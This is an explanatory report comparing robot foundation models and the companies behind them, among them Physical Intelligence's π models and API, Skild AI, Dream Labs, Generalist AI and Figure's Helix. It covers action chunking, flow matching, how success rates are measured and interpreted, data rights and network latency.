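# Robot foundation models and the embodied AI market: startups, in-house programmes and AI laboratories compared

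## How robots learn from data, and who builds the models

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot or vehicle. A central aim is a general-purpose robot that can do many different physical tasks, in places that nobody set up for it, without new engineering for each task. Some companies pursuing this aim sell a model that runs on other makers' robots, some build both the robot and the model, and some build robots for their own factories and warehouses. AI laboratories have joined them with general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude, which they developed for language, code and images. They connect these models to a robot through a harness, which is software that gives the model camera images, tools, memory and a way to command the robot.

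The older way to make a robot useful is to program it. An engineer specifies where an industrial arm should move, how fast, and when its gripper should close, and the arm repeats this for years. If a part arrives ten centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it unless the engineer foresaw the shift and added a sensor and a rule for it. This hardly matters in a building where objects and their positions never change, which is why most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses, as the startup Physical Intelligence argued in *π0.5* (2025). Programming becomes a problem when a robot must learn many tasks. In *Helix*, the announcement of its own model, the humanoid robot maker Figure said that a single new behaviour required hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations, and judged both too expensive for the variety of a home.

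A learned policy replaces motions programmed by hand. A policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. People demonstrate the task many times, mostly by teleoperation (controlling the robot remotely), and training adjusts the network until the movements it produces resemble the demonstrations. The Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) writes in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* that hundreds to thousands of demonstrations can produce policies for work that is hard to program, such as handling soft or transparent objects. The team also calls single-task policies brittle, because they generalise poorly when the task or surroundings differ from the demonstrations.

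The proposed remedy is a robot foundation model, a large model trained on varied physical data and meant as a common starting point for many tasks or robots. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task or robot. The Toyota team tried this with about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Its fine-tuned models needed less data for a new task than models trained from scratch, and they held up better when the testers changed the conditions.

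### From camera images to movement

The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The name comes from *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which took a vision-language model, a network that had learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and trained it to answer with movements. Each dimension of the gripper's motion was divided into 256 steps, and each step had its own token, so the model output a movement as a short string of numbers. The robot could use knowledge from the web, for instance by picking a rock when the task called for an improvised hammer, but its physical skills did not extend beyond those in the robot data. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, was also slow, producing one to three commands a second from a cloud server.

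Later designs kept the pretrained model but changed how movements are generated. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes its design in unusual detail, so it is a good example. One cycle runs as follows.

1. Two or three camera images enter the model, together with the instruction as text and the current angles of the robot's joints.
2. PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, encodes the images and the instruction as vectors of numbers.
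3. An "action expert", a smaller set of weights with 300 million parameters, combines those vectors with the joint angles and produces an action chunk: the next 50 movements, all at once.
4. The robot carries out part of the chunk, takes new images, and the cycle starts again. On robots that accept 50 commands a second, it executes 25 movements, or half a second's worth, and discards the rest.

On a consumer graphics card the whole computation took 73 milliseconds. Encoding the images and the instruction accounted for 46 of them.

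Physical Intelligence has kept this layout and added to it. Before each chunk, π0.5 writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then generates movements to match. The company released π0.7 in April 2026. According to The Decoder's article *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model has a 4-billion-parameter language model from Google and an 860-million-parameter action expert.

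Choosing how much of a chunk to execute before planning the next one involves a trade-off. π0 doesn't use new camera images while it carries out its 25 movements, so if a cup starts to slip, the robot can't respond until the next chunk. Replanning more often allows faster responses, but successive chunks can conflict. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm approaching an obstacle. If one chunk takes the arm above the obstacle and the next takes it below, switching halfway jerks the arm. Computing time adds to the problem, because the robot has moved on by the time the new chunk is ready. The paper's method, real-time chunking, computes the next chunk while the current one is still running. It freezes the movements that the robot will certainly have made by then and fills in the rest so that the two chunks join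 smoothly.

Some delay always remains. In tests that ran the model on a remote server, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, measured 108 milliseconds from image to chunk with their improved version. A robot making 50 movements a second would make about five in that time. *FASTER* (2026) reports that action chunking was still standard in VLAs in 2026, and criticises work on real-time control for concentrating on smooth joins between chunks and neglecting how soon a robot reacts.

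### Flow matching, with the sign checked

Suppose half the demonstrators moved a cup around the left side of a vase and half around the right. A network that learns to output a single best guess will average the two paths and send the cup into the vase. Flow matching avoids this by starting from random noise and shifting it in small steps until it becomes one of the plausible movements. Different starting noise may produce a path around the other side. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sets out the general method, and π0 applies it to action chunks.

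The training objective needs a few symbols.

- $o_t$ is the observation at robot time $t$: images, instruction and joint angles.
- $A_t$ is the chunk of 50 movements that the demonstrator made from that point.
- $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size as $A_t$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 and marks the position on the path from noise to action. It has nothing to do with time on the clock.
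- $A_t^{\tau} = \tau A_t + (1-\tau)\epsilon$ is the blend of the two at that position: pure noise at $\tau = 0$, the demonstrated chunk at $\tau = 1$.
- $v_\theta$ is the network's output, a velocity, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts.

Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A_t^{\tau}, o_t, \tau) - (A_t - \epsilon) \big\|^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over demonstrations, noise draws and values of $\tau$, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of squared differences. The target $A_t - \epsilon$ is the rate at which the blend changes as $\tau$ grows. To generate a chunk, the model begins with fresh noise and repeats the update $A_t^{\tau+\delta} = A_t^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta$, with a step size $\delta$ of 0.1 and therefore ten steps.

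The π0 paper gives the target with the opposite sign, as $\epsilon - A_t$. This must be a slip, because the paper's generation rule adds the velocity to move from noise towards action, and a velocity of noise minus action would move the wrong way. Black, Ren and colleagues repeated the formula a year later, but the code in their appendix trains on action minus noise.

For example, suppose the demonstrated movement of one joint is 0.8, in the model's scaled units, and the noise is −0.4. A quarter of the way from the noise to the movement, the blend is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the target velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If training has gone perfectly and only this movement suits the observation, the model predicts a velocity of 1.2 at each step. Generation starts at −0.4, and each of the ten steps adds 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, so it ends at −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8, the demonstrated movement.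 With the velocity's sign reversed, the first step would land on −0.52 and each later step would move further from 0.8.

### Slow models and fast controllers

Large pretrained models give robots general knowledge, but a robot hand touching an object needs corrections faster than such a model can produce them. Many systems therefore split the work between a large model and a smaller, faster one. In Helix, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters processes the camera image, the robot's state and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and condenses the task-relevant information into one vector. A second network, with 80 million parameters, uses the latest vector and fresh images to command the arms, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. It can therefore tighten a grip without waiting for the large model to interpret the scene again.

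The vector is always slightly out of date, so Figure built the same lag into training, and the fast network learned to work with old guidance. Google's Gemini Robotics and Nvidia's GR00T use similar splits. π0 also has a large part and a small part, but they run at the same rate because every new chunk needs a pass through both.

Black, Galliker and Levine point out that the split limits the size of the fast network and requires its own training recipe. That network has to contain all the physical skill a task demands between two updates, and 80 million parameters may not be enough for everything that hands do.

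### Demonstrations, practice and prediction

Most of the training described so far is imitation of demonstrations. Demonstrations without mistakes don't show a robot how to recover from them, for example by picking up a dropped shirt. Black, Brown and colleagues first trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of broad data of uneven quality, which included mistakes and corrections. They then trained it on cleaner demonstrations of particular tasks, using 5 hours for the simplest and 100 or more for the hardest. They found that a model trained only on clean data recovered poorly from mistakes.

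In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Physical Intelligence used it in November 2025 to raise the success rate and throughput of the model π\*0.6. In March 2026, the company applied it to precise manipulation, using a version of the method that learns quickly on the robot itself. Real attempts take time and need supervision, and failures can break things.

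Robots can practise in simulation, where a reset takes almost no time or effort. But simulators get some of the physics wrong, and wet or transparent surfaces are among the hard cases. The Toyota team mixed simulated and real demonstrations in training, partly so that it could test its models in both settings.

World-action models learn from video how scenes change, and use that prediction to choose movements. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) defines them as models that couple an action to a forecast of what comes next, whereas an ordinary, reactive VLA goes straight from the current images to an action. Some designs couple the two more tightly than others. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes some that generate the future images first and derive the movement from them, some that generate both together, and some that use prediction only as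 an extra training task. Much of the appeal is in the data these models can use. AffordanceWAM, one of the designs reviewed in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), learns prediction from videos of people and actions from robot demonstrations. However, generating good video takes a lot of computing and can slow the control loop, as *ZimaBlue* (2026) notes.

### What a success rate means

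Nearly every claim about these robots is based on a success rate, which depends heavily on what the testers counted. When Black, Brown and colleagues had π0 clear a table of 12 objects, the score was the share of objects that ended up in the right bin. An average of 0.5 could mean that the robot sorted half the objects in every trial, or that it sorted all of them in half the trials and none in the others. The difference would matter to a restaurant. The Toyota team reports separately how often the robot finishes the whole job (success rate) and how much of the job it gets through (task completion). These two measures differ widely for long jobs because the success rates of the stages multiply. A robot that gets through each of five stages 95% of the time finishes the whole job only 77% of the time.

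Retries and human help also make success rates harder to interpret. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn that 90% success with retries is not the same as 90% at the first attempt, and they want testers to report assisted successes separately. If a person frees a snagged sleeve and the robot then completes the fold, a photograph of the result won't show that the robot had help. For robots that run all day, the number of interventions per hour of operation is a more useful measure.

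"Zero-shot" means that testers gave the model no extra training for something it had not met before, but that something may be a place, an object, a task or a robot. A high score on one does not carry over to another. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 on familiar kinds of chore in homes absent from its training data, and said that new skills were not the goal. In *π0.7* (2026), the company claimed success on tasks missing from the training data, and in folding laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry data. Even a change that looks trivial to a person can greatly affect the results. Gao and colleagues cite a test on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, in which moving the camera cut one model's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%.

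Testers also choose how hard the task is, so a company can get a success rate above 90% by choosing easier tasks or test conditions. The Toyota team aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, where differences between models are easiest to see. It cautions that its absolute figures would change with the starting positions of the objects or the number of demonstrations.

Small samples add a further problem, and robot tests are usually small because each trial takes minutes of somebody's time. If a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 trials, its true success rate could be quite different from 95%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates consistent with the result. For rates near 0 or 1, Gao and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval or the similar Wilson interval. Here the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 75.1%, the lowest true rate at which 19 or more successes would occur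 in 2.5% of such tests, to 99.9%, the highest rate at which 19 or fewer would. The same result therefore fits both a robot that fails one time in four and one that almost never fails. A perfect 20 out of 20 raises the lower end only to 83.2%.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | Wilson |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% | Wilson |
| 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% | Clopper–Pearson |
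| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% | Clopper–Pearson |

The intervals for ten trials come from *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), and the π0 experiments also used ten trials per task. Ten trials are enough to distinguish a model that works from one that barely does, since the intervals for 10 of 10 and 1 of 10 are far apart, but they are far too few to rank two good models. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each. In a pancake-making test analysed in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%), but there was still an 11% chance that the lower-scoring policy was better.

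The Toyota team followed better practice, running 50 trials per task for each model and condition, in random order and without telling the testers which model was running. Graded scores can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case where establishing a difference takes 80 pass-or-fail trials, but only 18 when testers score progress. However, 50 trials at one table measure performance only at that table. Where sites differ a lot, testing at more of them can be more informative than repeating the test at one.

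### Who supplies what

Putting a robot to work in a customer's building takes several kinds of supplier. Chip makers sell the processors that models train and run on. Model makers train the policy, and robot makers supply the arms, hands, motors and cameras. Integrators install the robot at the site, connect it to existing equipment and adapt it to the job.

A company can work in one of these layers or most of them. Physical Intelligence is an independent model maker, a company whose main product is a model for robots that others build. In 2026 it opened a test version of a service, described in *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, that lets other firms upload demonstrations, fine-tune its models and run them over the internet. It argues for separate layers because construction, surgery and warehouse work each need a whole company, and none of these companies should have to solve robot intelligence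 from scratch. Figure is an integrated robot startup: it builds both the humanoid and the model, and runs the model on two processors inside the robot. Where the model runs matters in practice, since some of Physical Intelligence's early partners had trouble with their network connections.

The terms "startup" and "in-house" overlap, although companies and reporters often contrast them. Figure, for example, is a startup that develops its model in-house, since "startup" describes a company's age and funding and "in-house" describes where the work happens. The term "in-house programme" is more useful when limited to robot-model development inside a company that also controls the robot, the workplace or a larger AI business. Even this narrower definition can cover both a car maker with its own assembly line and an AI laboratory with no factory.

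A useful way to compare companies is by how much control they have over the model, the robot, the data and the workplace. A company that controls the robot can move a camera or redesign a finger when the model performs poorly. One that controls the workplace can simplify the job, decide how many unfamiliar situations the robot encounters, and see every failure. Failures show which demonstrations to collect next, so a company that sells its model to others depends on its customers to report them. Control of the model is often only partial, because developers build on models made by others. Figure trained Helix on its own robot data, but the slower of its two parts began as an open vision-language model, and Physical Intelligence built π0 on PaliGemma.

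## One model sold to many robot makers

An independent model maker gives up control of the robot and the workplace in the hope that its model will be used in many robots and workplaces. Physical Intelligence (2026) makes the case for this approach in *The Physical Intelligence Layer* by comparing robotics with software. A developer building an app that understands language can pay to use an existing language model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet. But to make a robot pack boxes, a developer must first build controllers, data pipelines and a model, and several of these are unsolved research problems. The company argues that selling these components ready-made would make it much cheaper to try new uses for robots.

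A supplier to construction, surgery and warehouse firms would also see a wider range of tasks than any one of them, and Physical Intelligence says that wider use teaches it how to improve its models. Two of its researchers, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, argue in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that a lack of intelligence has held robots back more than a lack of good hardware.

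Two Physical Intelligence customers have given figures for robots that run its π0.6 model. Weave Robotics folds laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, Ultra packs online orders in warehouses, and both fine-tuned the model on their own recordings. When Physical Intelligence also included Weave's recordings in the base model's training, missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by half. Ultra's robots packed more items an hour after the same change. So a customer gains when the shared model is trained on that customer's recordings. The case for selling one model to many robot makers also depends on customers gaining from each other's recordings, which neither result tests.

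An experiment with π0.5 comes closer. Physical Intelligence had a robot put unfamiliar objects in a drawer. Success fell from 94% to 49% when the company trained the model without the data from other types of robot that π0 had learned from. This is good evidence that varied data helps, though customers' data may be less varied than a set researchers put together for training.

### From π0 to π0.7

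Physical Intelligence introduced π0 in October 2024, after eight months of work. This single model could control several kinds of robot, either from an instruction or after fine-tuning. Testers still ran it in places that closely resembled those in its training data.

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model intended to work in unfamiliar homes. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from the mobile robots used in the tests. The rest included data from simpler robots in other homes, images and questions from the web, and recordings of people coaching a robot through a chore step by step. Performance in new homes rose as the company added training locations, and after about 100 locations it approached that of a model trained in the test homes. The robot still often misjudged both what to do next and how to move.

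By February 2026 Physical Intelligence's partners were running π0.6 at customers' sites. Ultra found that it followed instructions more closely than π0.5, which let Ultra split a packing job into smaller steps and support more customers' procedures. The model also had more ways to recover when something unusual happened. A variant, π\*0.6, had added reinforcement learning. π0.7 followed on 16 April 2026, and its main advance was combining skills and robots that had not appeared together in training, as in the laundry test described earlier. It was still the newest model on the company's research page when the company opened its API in October.

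### How the API works

Physical Intelligence worked closely with each robot company in its early partnerships. The robots had different problems, such as an inside-out garment for one partner's and an ingredient that wouldn't stay in the scoop for another's, but the process for fixing them was much the same. The Pi API, which opened in beta with a waiting list on 13 October 2026, lets customers repeat that process themselves.

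1. The customer records demonstrations on its own robot and uploads them.
2. It starts a fine-tuning run, on computers that Physical Intelligence manages.
3. The customer's robot connects to the fine-tuned model through a hosted gateway. It sends what its cameras and joints register, and receives movements.
4. Staff watch the robot work, note where it fails, and record new demonstrations of those situations. They then return to the first step.

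Almond, a San Francisco company, builds a two-armed robot named Axol for other robot developers, and wants Axol eventually to build itself. It used the API to teach Axol to deburr the spacers used in the robot's own assembly. Deburring removes the rough edges that machining leaves on these small metal or plastic parts. If the robot holds a spacer at an angle that hides one edge, a team using the API can record a few examples of turning the part, upload them and fine-tune the model again, instead of programming a rule for that angle. Almond's small team had a working model after four days of rounds of recording and fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence shows the result on video at normal speed but gives no success rate, so the robot's reliability is unclear.

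Among the other early users, a company called Actor uses a wheel loader with nobody in the cab to fill a dump truck in Utah, and others work in dairy farming, cooking and manufacturing. Most of the applications, in countries as far apart as Japan and Switzerland, ran on models in the cloud, which led to the network problems mentioned earlier. The beta has interested investors, but *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had not earned any revenue by late October.

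A developer can also use the older models without the API. In February 2025 Physical Intelligence released π0 in a public code repository, openpi. The release included the model's weights, versions already fine-tuned for simple tasks on two common research robots, and code for further fine-tuning. *Physical Intelligence open-sources Pi0 robotics foundation model* (Hernández Dalas, 2025) reported that 1 to 20 hours of data were enough to adapt π0 to various tasks in the company's own experiments. The company later released π0.5 in the same way, but offers its newer models only through partnerships and the API.

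Customers can choose between the open weights and the API. With the open weights, they can run the model on their own computers, change it and keep their data to themselves. But they have to supply the computing power and machine-learning engineers, which API customers don't need to do, and they start from a model a year older than π0.7.

### Skild AI

Skild AI, founded in Pittsburgh in 2023, also sells a model for other companies' robots, but it starts from the customer's site. *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*, which the company published in September 2026, argues that work on deployment can't wait until the research is finished. Skild AI took a week to teach its model to cook a first egg, and two more months to make that work reliably with different eggs and kitchens. Factory robots must also keep pace, because if five robots and five people share a production line, one accurate but slow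 robot holds up all ten stations.

The number of companies using Skild's software rose from eight in early 2026 to more than 60 by September, with hundreds of robots between them, according to Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*. These robots move goods, make deliveries, inspect sites, guard buildings and prepare food. ABB Robotics and Universal Robots, two large makers of industrial arms, are adding Skild's model to their products, according to AAP's *Skild AI Expands Generalized Robot Intelligence Across Industries*. Customers can also use the model through a cloud service. They upload a robot's specifications, and the service generates a control interface that lets them request whole actions without programming the motions, according to Sacra's *Skild as Robotics Infrastructure Platform*.

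Skild introduced its newest model, S1, in August 2026. An operator films a person doing a task and gives the video to S1 as a prompt, without changing the model's weights. Skild says this avoids collecting new data whenever a supplier changes a part or a factory moves a workstation. According to Skild's own figures, S1 succeeds 96% of the time on tasks from its training and 66% on new ones, and one video replaces about 380 fine-tuning examples.

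A success rate of 66% is too low for a factory, and Skild's best-known trial, at an Nvidia factory in Houston, used more than a single video. Skild's earlier model had needed three days of data collection there to reach 95% accuracy. Skild's co-founder Abhinav Gupta said that S1 reached 98.9% with three hours of data, as Crow (2026) reported in *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*. Customers are probably more interested in that large saving than in the video prompt. But Gupta expected S1 to be ready for installation only in 2027, so Skild's present customers and income mostly reflect its earlier software. Nvidia is also a less independent customer than most, because it supplies Skild's computing and, according to Tutova (2026) in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, has invested in Skild.

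### Dream Labs and Generalist AI

Dream Labs, founded by former Nvidia researchers, tries to do without demonstrations altogether. It opened a public API on 19 October 2026 for Dream-1, a world-action model. *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (Dream Labs, 2026) describes a deadlock in which people buy a robot once it is useful, but making it useful takes data from that robot, which exist only after people have bought it. Cars avoided this problem because people drove them anyway. If a model can do something useful on a robot it has never controlled, the first buyers no longer have to wait for the data.

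With a few lines of code, a user can connect a robot to Dream-1, send camera images and an instruction, and receive movements. To work on different robots, Dream-1 outputs the position of each gripper and whether it should open or close, and the robot's own software calculates the joint angles. This makes the model easy to connect, but because it doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, it can fail near obstacles or when a joint reaches its limit, as 吕 (2026) explains in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Dream-1 works only with two-armed robots that have simple two-fingered grippers, and it can't control walking or a humanlike hand.

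Dream Labs advertises prices from $3 an hour, although *Robot Brains For 75 Cents/Hour?* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a starting price of 75 cents. At $3, controlling a robot for 40 hours a week would cost about $6,200 a year, three times the price of the cheapest two-armed setup that the company mentions. Koetsier reports an 80% success rate on simple pick-and-place jobs. For customers who need more, Dream Labs offers to fine-tune a model within hours from a small set of demonstrations, so in demanding work its product begins to resemble Physical Intelligence's. The company hopes for early growth from hobbyists and households, who it argues will buy a robot that is merely cheap and fun, whereas a business compares a robot with a worker on cost, speed and reliability.

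Generalist AI has revealed more about its models than about how it will sell them. It introduced GEN-0 in late 2025, GEN-1 in April 2026 and GEN-1.5 in August. It trained GEN-1 from scratch on half a million hours of real-world data, much of it from people wearing recording devices. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that only selected partners could use GEN-1. According to The Robot Report, the company said that GEN-1 could succeed at some tasks more than 99% of the time after further training, but that some jobs need a success rate above 99%.

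GEN-1.5 can learn from one example without retraining, as S1 can, but its example is a recording of 3 to 12 seconds that contains movements as well as images, which a person can make with a pair of handheld grippers. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data raised this to 83%. A customer could therefore get a rough version of a skill in seconds and improve it the same day. If these success rates keep rising, fine-tuning will become a smaller part of what any model maker can charge for.

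### Data, failures and rivals

The comparison with language-model APIs is weakest on data. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, business customers keep the rights to what they send, and Anthropic may not train its models on it. The independents' business case depends on learning from customers' data. Physical Intelligence trained π0.6 on recordings from Weave and Ultra, and Skild plans to bring data from all its deployments back into its general model. A robot company may own its recordings and still lose much of their value once a competitor can rent a model trained on them. Komo's directory entry *Robotics AI / Physical AI Foundation Models* describes the data Skild collects as anonymised, but a recording without the customer's name still shows the customer's technique.

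The companies reply that customers get a better model in return, and Weave's results support them. Skild AI also answers the objection that a deployed robot repeats one task and so teaches a general model very little. It accepts that the thousandth recording of the same bottle cap adds little for a robot that can already open it, but argues that recordings from many such specialised robots are still valuable to a model that has mastered none of their tasks. Exchanging data for a better model suits a company whose advantage lies in its hardware, service or customer relations, but is a poor choice for one whose main asset is a skill that nobody else's robot has.

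The robot company now handles most failures on site. When π0.6 makes a mistake in the laundromat, Weave's remote staff correct it, and Ultra has a similar team for its warehouses. Ultra then uses the corrections as training data, which improves the model but doesn't settle who pays for a broken product. The fault could lie in the base model, the customer's demonstrations, the network or a worn gripper. Skild treats installation, repair and later changes as part of its research, so it is more directly involved in handling failures than a supplier that offers only an API.

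Responsibility will become a more pressing matter in Europe from 20 January 2027, when the EU's Machinery Regulation begins to cover AI-based safety functions and machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Popa thinks its drafters had in mind cases like a model that performs tasks absent from its training data. That reading is debatable for S1, because watching a video doesn't change its weights. Updates from the supplier may be a harder problem. Physical Intelligence promotes its ability to replace the models behind its API quickly, but a customer that has tested a robot for safety with one model would need to test it again with the next.

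Customers can also become rivals. Every successful run through an API leaves the customer with a recording of good movements, which could help it train its own model. OpenAI addresses the equivalent risk in its services agreement, which generally forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Customers can also leave without building a model. In November 2026 Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) named Ultra among the launch partners for a free world-action model, nine months after Ultra had praised π0.6. Physical Intelligence is responding by continuing to improve its models. It plans to keep offering the latest ones through the API, and Ultra reported a clear gain with each generation up to π0.6.

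A model supplier can also become its customers' competitor. Physical Intelligence's view that each application needs a whole company implies that it will leave those businesses to others. Skild has moved further into them. According to Komo, Skild bought Zebra's Symmetry Fulfillment platform, which coordinates fleets of warehouse robots, in April 2026. A warehouse-automation firm that licenses Skild's model might now compete with Skild for the same contract.

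### Control over a network

A robot that gets its movements from a distant computer depends on the connection. π0.5 produces one second of movement at a time, and the remote-server tests described earlier took 108 milliseconds from image to movements. Suppose a robot with those figures takes a new image every half second. It has about 0.4 seconds of planned movement left just before each new set arrives, so it will run out if the connection adds a longer delay than that. And if a cup starts to slip just after the robot has taken an image, the arm won't receive the model's response for about 0.6 seconds.

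A half-second delay matters little when a robot folds a shirt, and Physical Intelligence designed real-time chunking to hide the delay between chunks of actions. But real-time chunking can't make the robot detect a slip sooner. Faster corrections have to come from a controller on the robot. That controller also has to determine whether to stop if the connection fails, which matters more for a wheel loader than for a laundry robot.

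Running the whole model on the robot would avoid the network, but the model may be too large. DreamZero, the research model that preceded Dream-1, has 14 billion parameters and had to run in the cloud when AWS, Amazon's cloud business, adapted it for a robot maker. Customers can also use smaller open models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reported that in December 2026 Multiverse Computing cut π0.5 by 60% to run on a small on-board computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, where the original had run out of space. Multiverse could do this because Physical Intelligence had published the weights, but nobody outside Physical Intelligence can do the same with π0.7.

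## Startups that build the robot and the model together

Integrated robot startups build both the robot and its model, so they can change either, unlike companies that rent a model for their robots or sell only models. Sacra's *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer*, a piece of investor research, makes the commercial case that the best robot model may be the one that comes with the robot, trained on that robot's own mistakes and included in one monthly price.

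The technical argument for building the robot and the model together is that one company can change both to solve a problem. For example, when a robot reaches into a medicine box for a pill, its fingers may block its head camera's view. A model supplier can only collect more demonstrations with the same blocked view. A company that also designs the hand can put a camera in the palm and train the model to use it, which requires a model that can take the camera's images as input. A model for many robots can't rely on sensors that only some of them have, and Dream-1 works across robots partly because it is limited to two-fingered grippers.

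A startup that builds both the robot and the model can also fix more kinds of failure. When a robot drops a glass, the cause may be a worn motor, a badly placed camera or the model. The startup can fix any of these, while an independent model maker can only change the model. Customers also benefit because one company is responsible for the whole machine.

### Figure's three versions of Helix

Figure has taken integration further than most. It ended a partnership with OpenAI so that it could develop its own models, and it makes its own batteries and actuators (the motorised units that move the joints). According to Sacra's *Hardware-Coupled AI for Humanoids*, Figure expects this to make its robots more reliable and each one cheaper to deploy.

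The first Helix, from February 2025, controlled only the upper body, using the slow and fast networks described earlier. Figure trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation. To label the recordings, Figure showed clips to a vision-language model and asked what instruction would have led to each movement. Helix controlled 35 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) and estimated how much of the task it had finished, so that the robot could stop and begin the next one. Figure used a single set of weights for everything in its demonstrations, including handing groceries to a second robot, without fine-tuning for any task.

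The next version also had to control the legs, which is difficult because lifting a box shifts the robot's balance and stepping forward changes what it can reach. Engineers often avoid this problem by using separate controllers for walking and grasping and running them one at a time, so the robot walks, stops, steadies itself and then reaches. In early 2026, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* described a model that controls walking and grasping at the same time. It kept the two existing networks, which Figure calls System 2 and System 1, and added a third below them.

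| Level | What it does | Helix (February 2025) | Helix 02 (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction, and passes guidance down | 7 to 9 times a second | Also puts the steps of long jobs in order |
| System 1 | Turns guidance and sensor readings into target positions | 200 times a second, upper body | 200 times a second, whole body |
| System 0 | Keeps the robot balanced while it moves to those targets | None | 1,000 times a second |

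When the robot is told to carry some bowls to the counter, System 2 recognises the bowls and the counter and passes guidance to System 1, which sets targets for every joint from the legs to the fingers. System 0 converts the targets into commands for the actuators and corrects the robot's balance as the weight of the bowls shifts. If System 2 still runs about eight times a second, as in the first Helix, System 1 updates the targets about 25 times and System 0 issues about 125 commands before the guidance changes.

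System 0 is a small network, with 10 million parameters. Figure trained it to imitate more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, converted to fit the robot's joints. The training ran entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. Figure varied the physical conditions in these environments so that the network would also work on real robots. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

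Helix 02 runs on the Figure 03 robot, which has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. In one demonstration, the robot uses its palm camera to find a pill that its head camera can't see, then confirms its grip by touch. In another, it pushes exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe, adjusting its force as the plunger's resistance varies. In the longest, which lasts four minutes, it unloads and reloads a dishwasher through 61 actions and closes a drawer with its hip because its hands are full. Figure says that all of this was autonomous, but it published the videos without success rates, so viewers can't tell how many attempts each one took.

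### Why Helix 2.5 started from nothing

Helix 2.5, which Figure announced on 17 September 2026, differs from its predecessor, Helix 02, mainly in how it was trained. Helix 02 began as a pretrained vision-language model and learned its tasks from data that Figure collected where the robot would work. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Helix 2.5 began with random weights, and Figure pretrained it only on Index, its own dataset of people doing everyday tasks.

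Figure's *Introducing Index* argues that the internet lacks the data a general-purpose robot needs. A vision-language model has learned from the web what a duvet looks like, but web pages contain little about how to grip one, pull it straight and walk round the bed to do the other side. People make beds every day and can record themselves doing it.

Because Figure started from random weights, it could also measure what Index contributed. It trained a second model with the same architecture and task data but no pretraining. In 30 homes that were new to both, the model with Index completed 56% of its trials and the other about 8%. The set-up leaves Index as the only explanation for the difference. The test doesn't show that Index is a better starting point than a vision-language model, because neither model started from one. Another of Figure's comparisons addresses that question more directly.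 On the same task, Helix 2.5 needed half as much task data as a Helix 02 policy to reach a similar success rate, even though the Helix 02 data came from the place where Figure tested that policy. This result is encouraging for Figure, although other parts of the system may also have changed between the two versions.

Helix 2.5 is less general than the first Helix in one respect. 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, points out that Figure fine-tuned a separate version of the pretrained model for each of the three chores in the test. The first Helix, from 2025, used one set of weights for all its tasks, though they were easier. Helix 2.5 may also have lost some knowledge from the web. The first Helix picked up a toy cactus when Figure asked it for "the desert item". Figure adds text captions to its Index recordings, which could teach some of these associations, but recordings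 of people doing their housework cover far fewer subjects than the web does.

For the company's strategy, the change removes a dependency on somebody else's open model, and Figure now controls the whole of its model's training.

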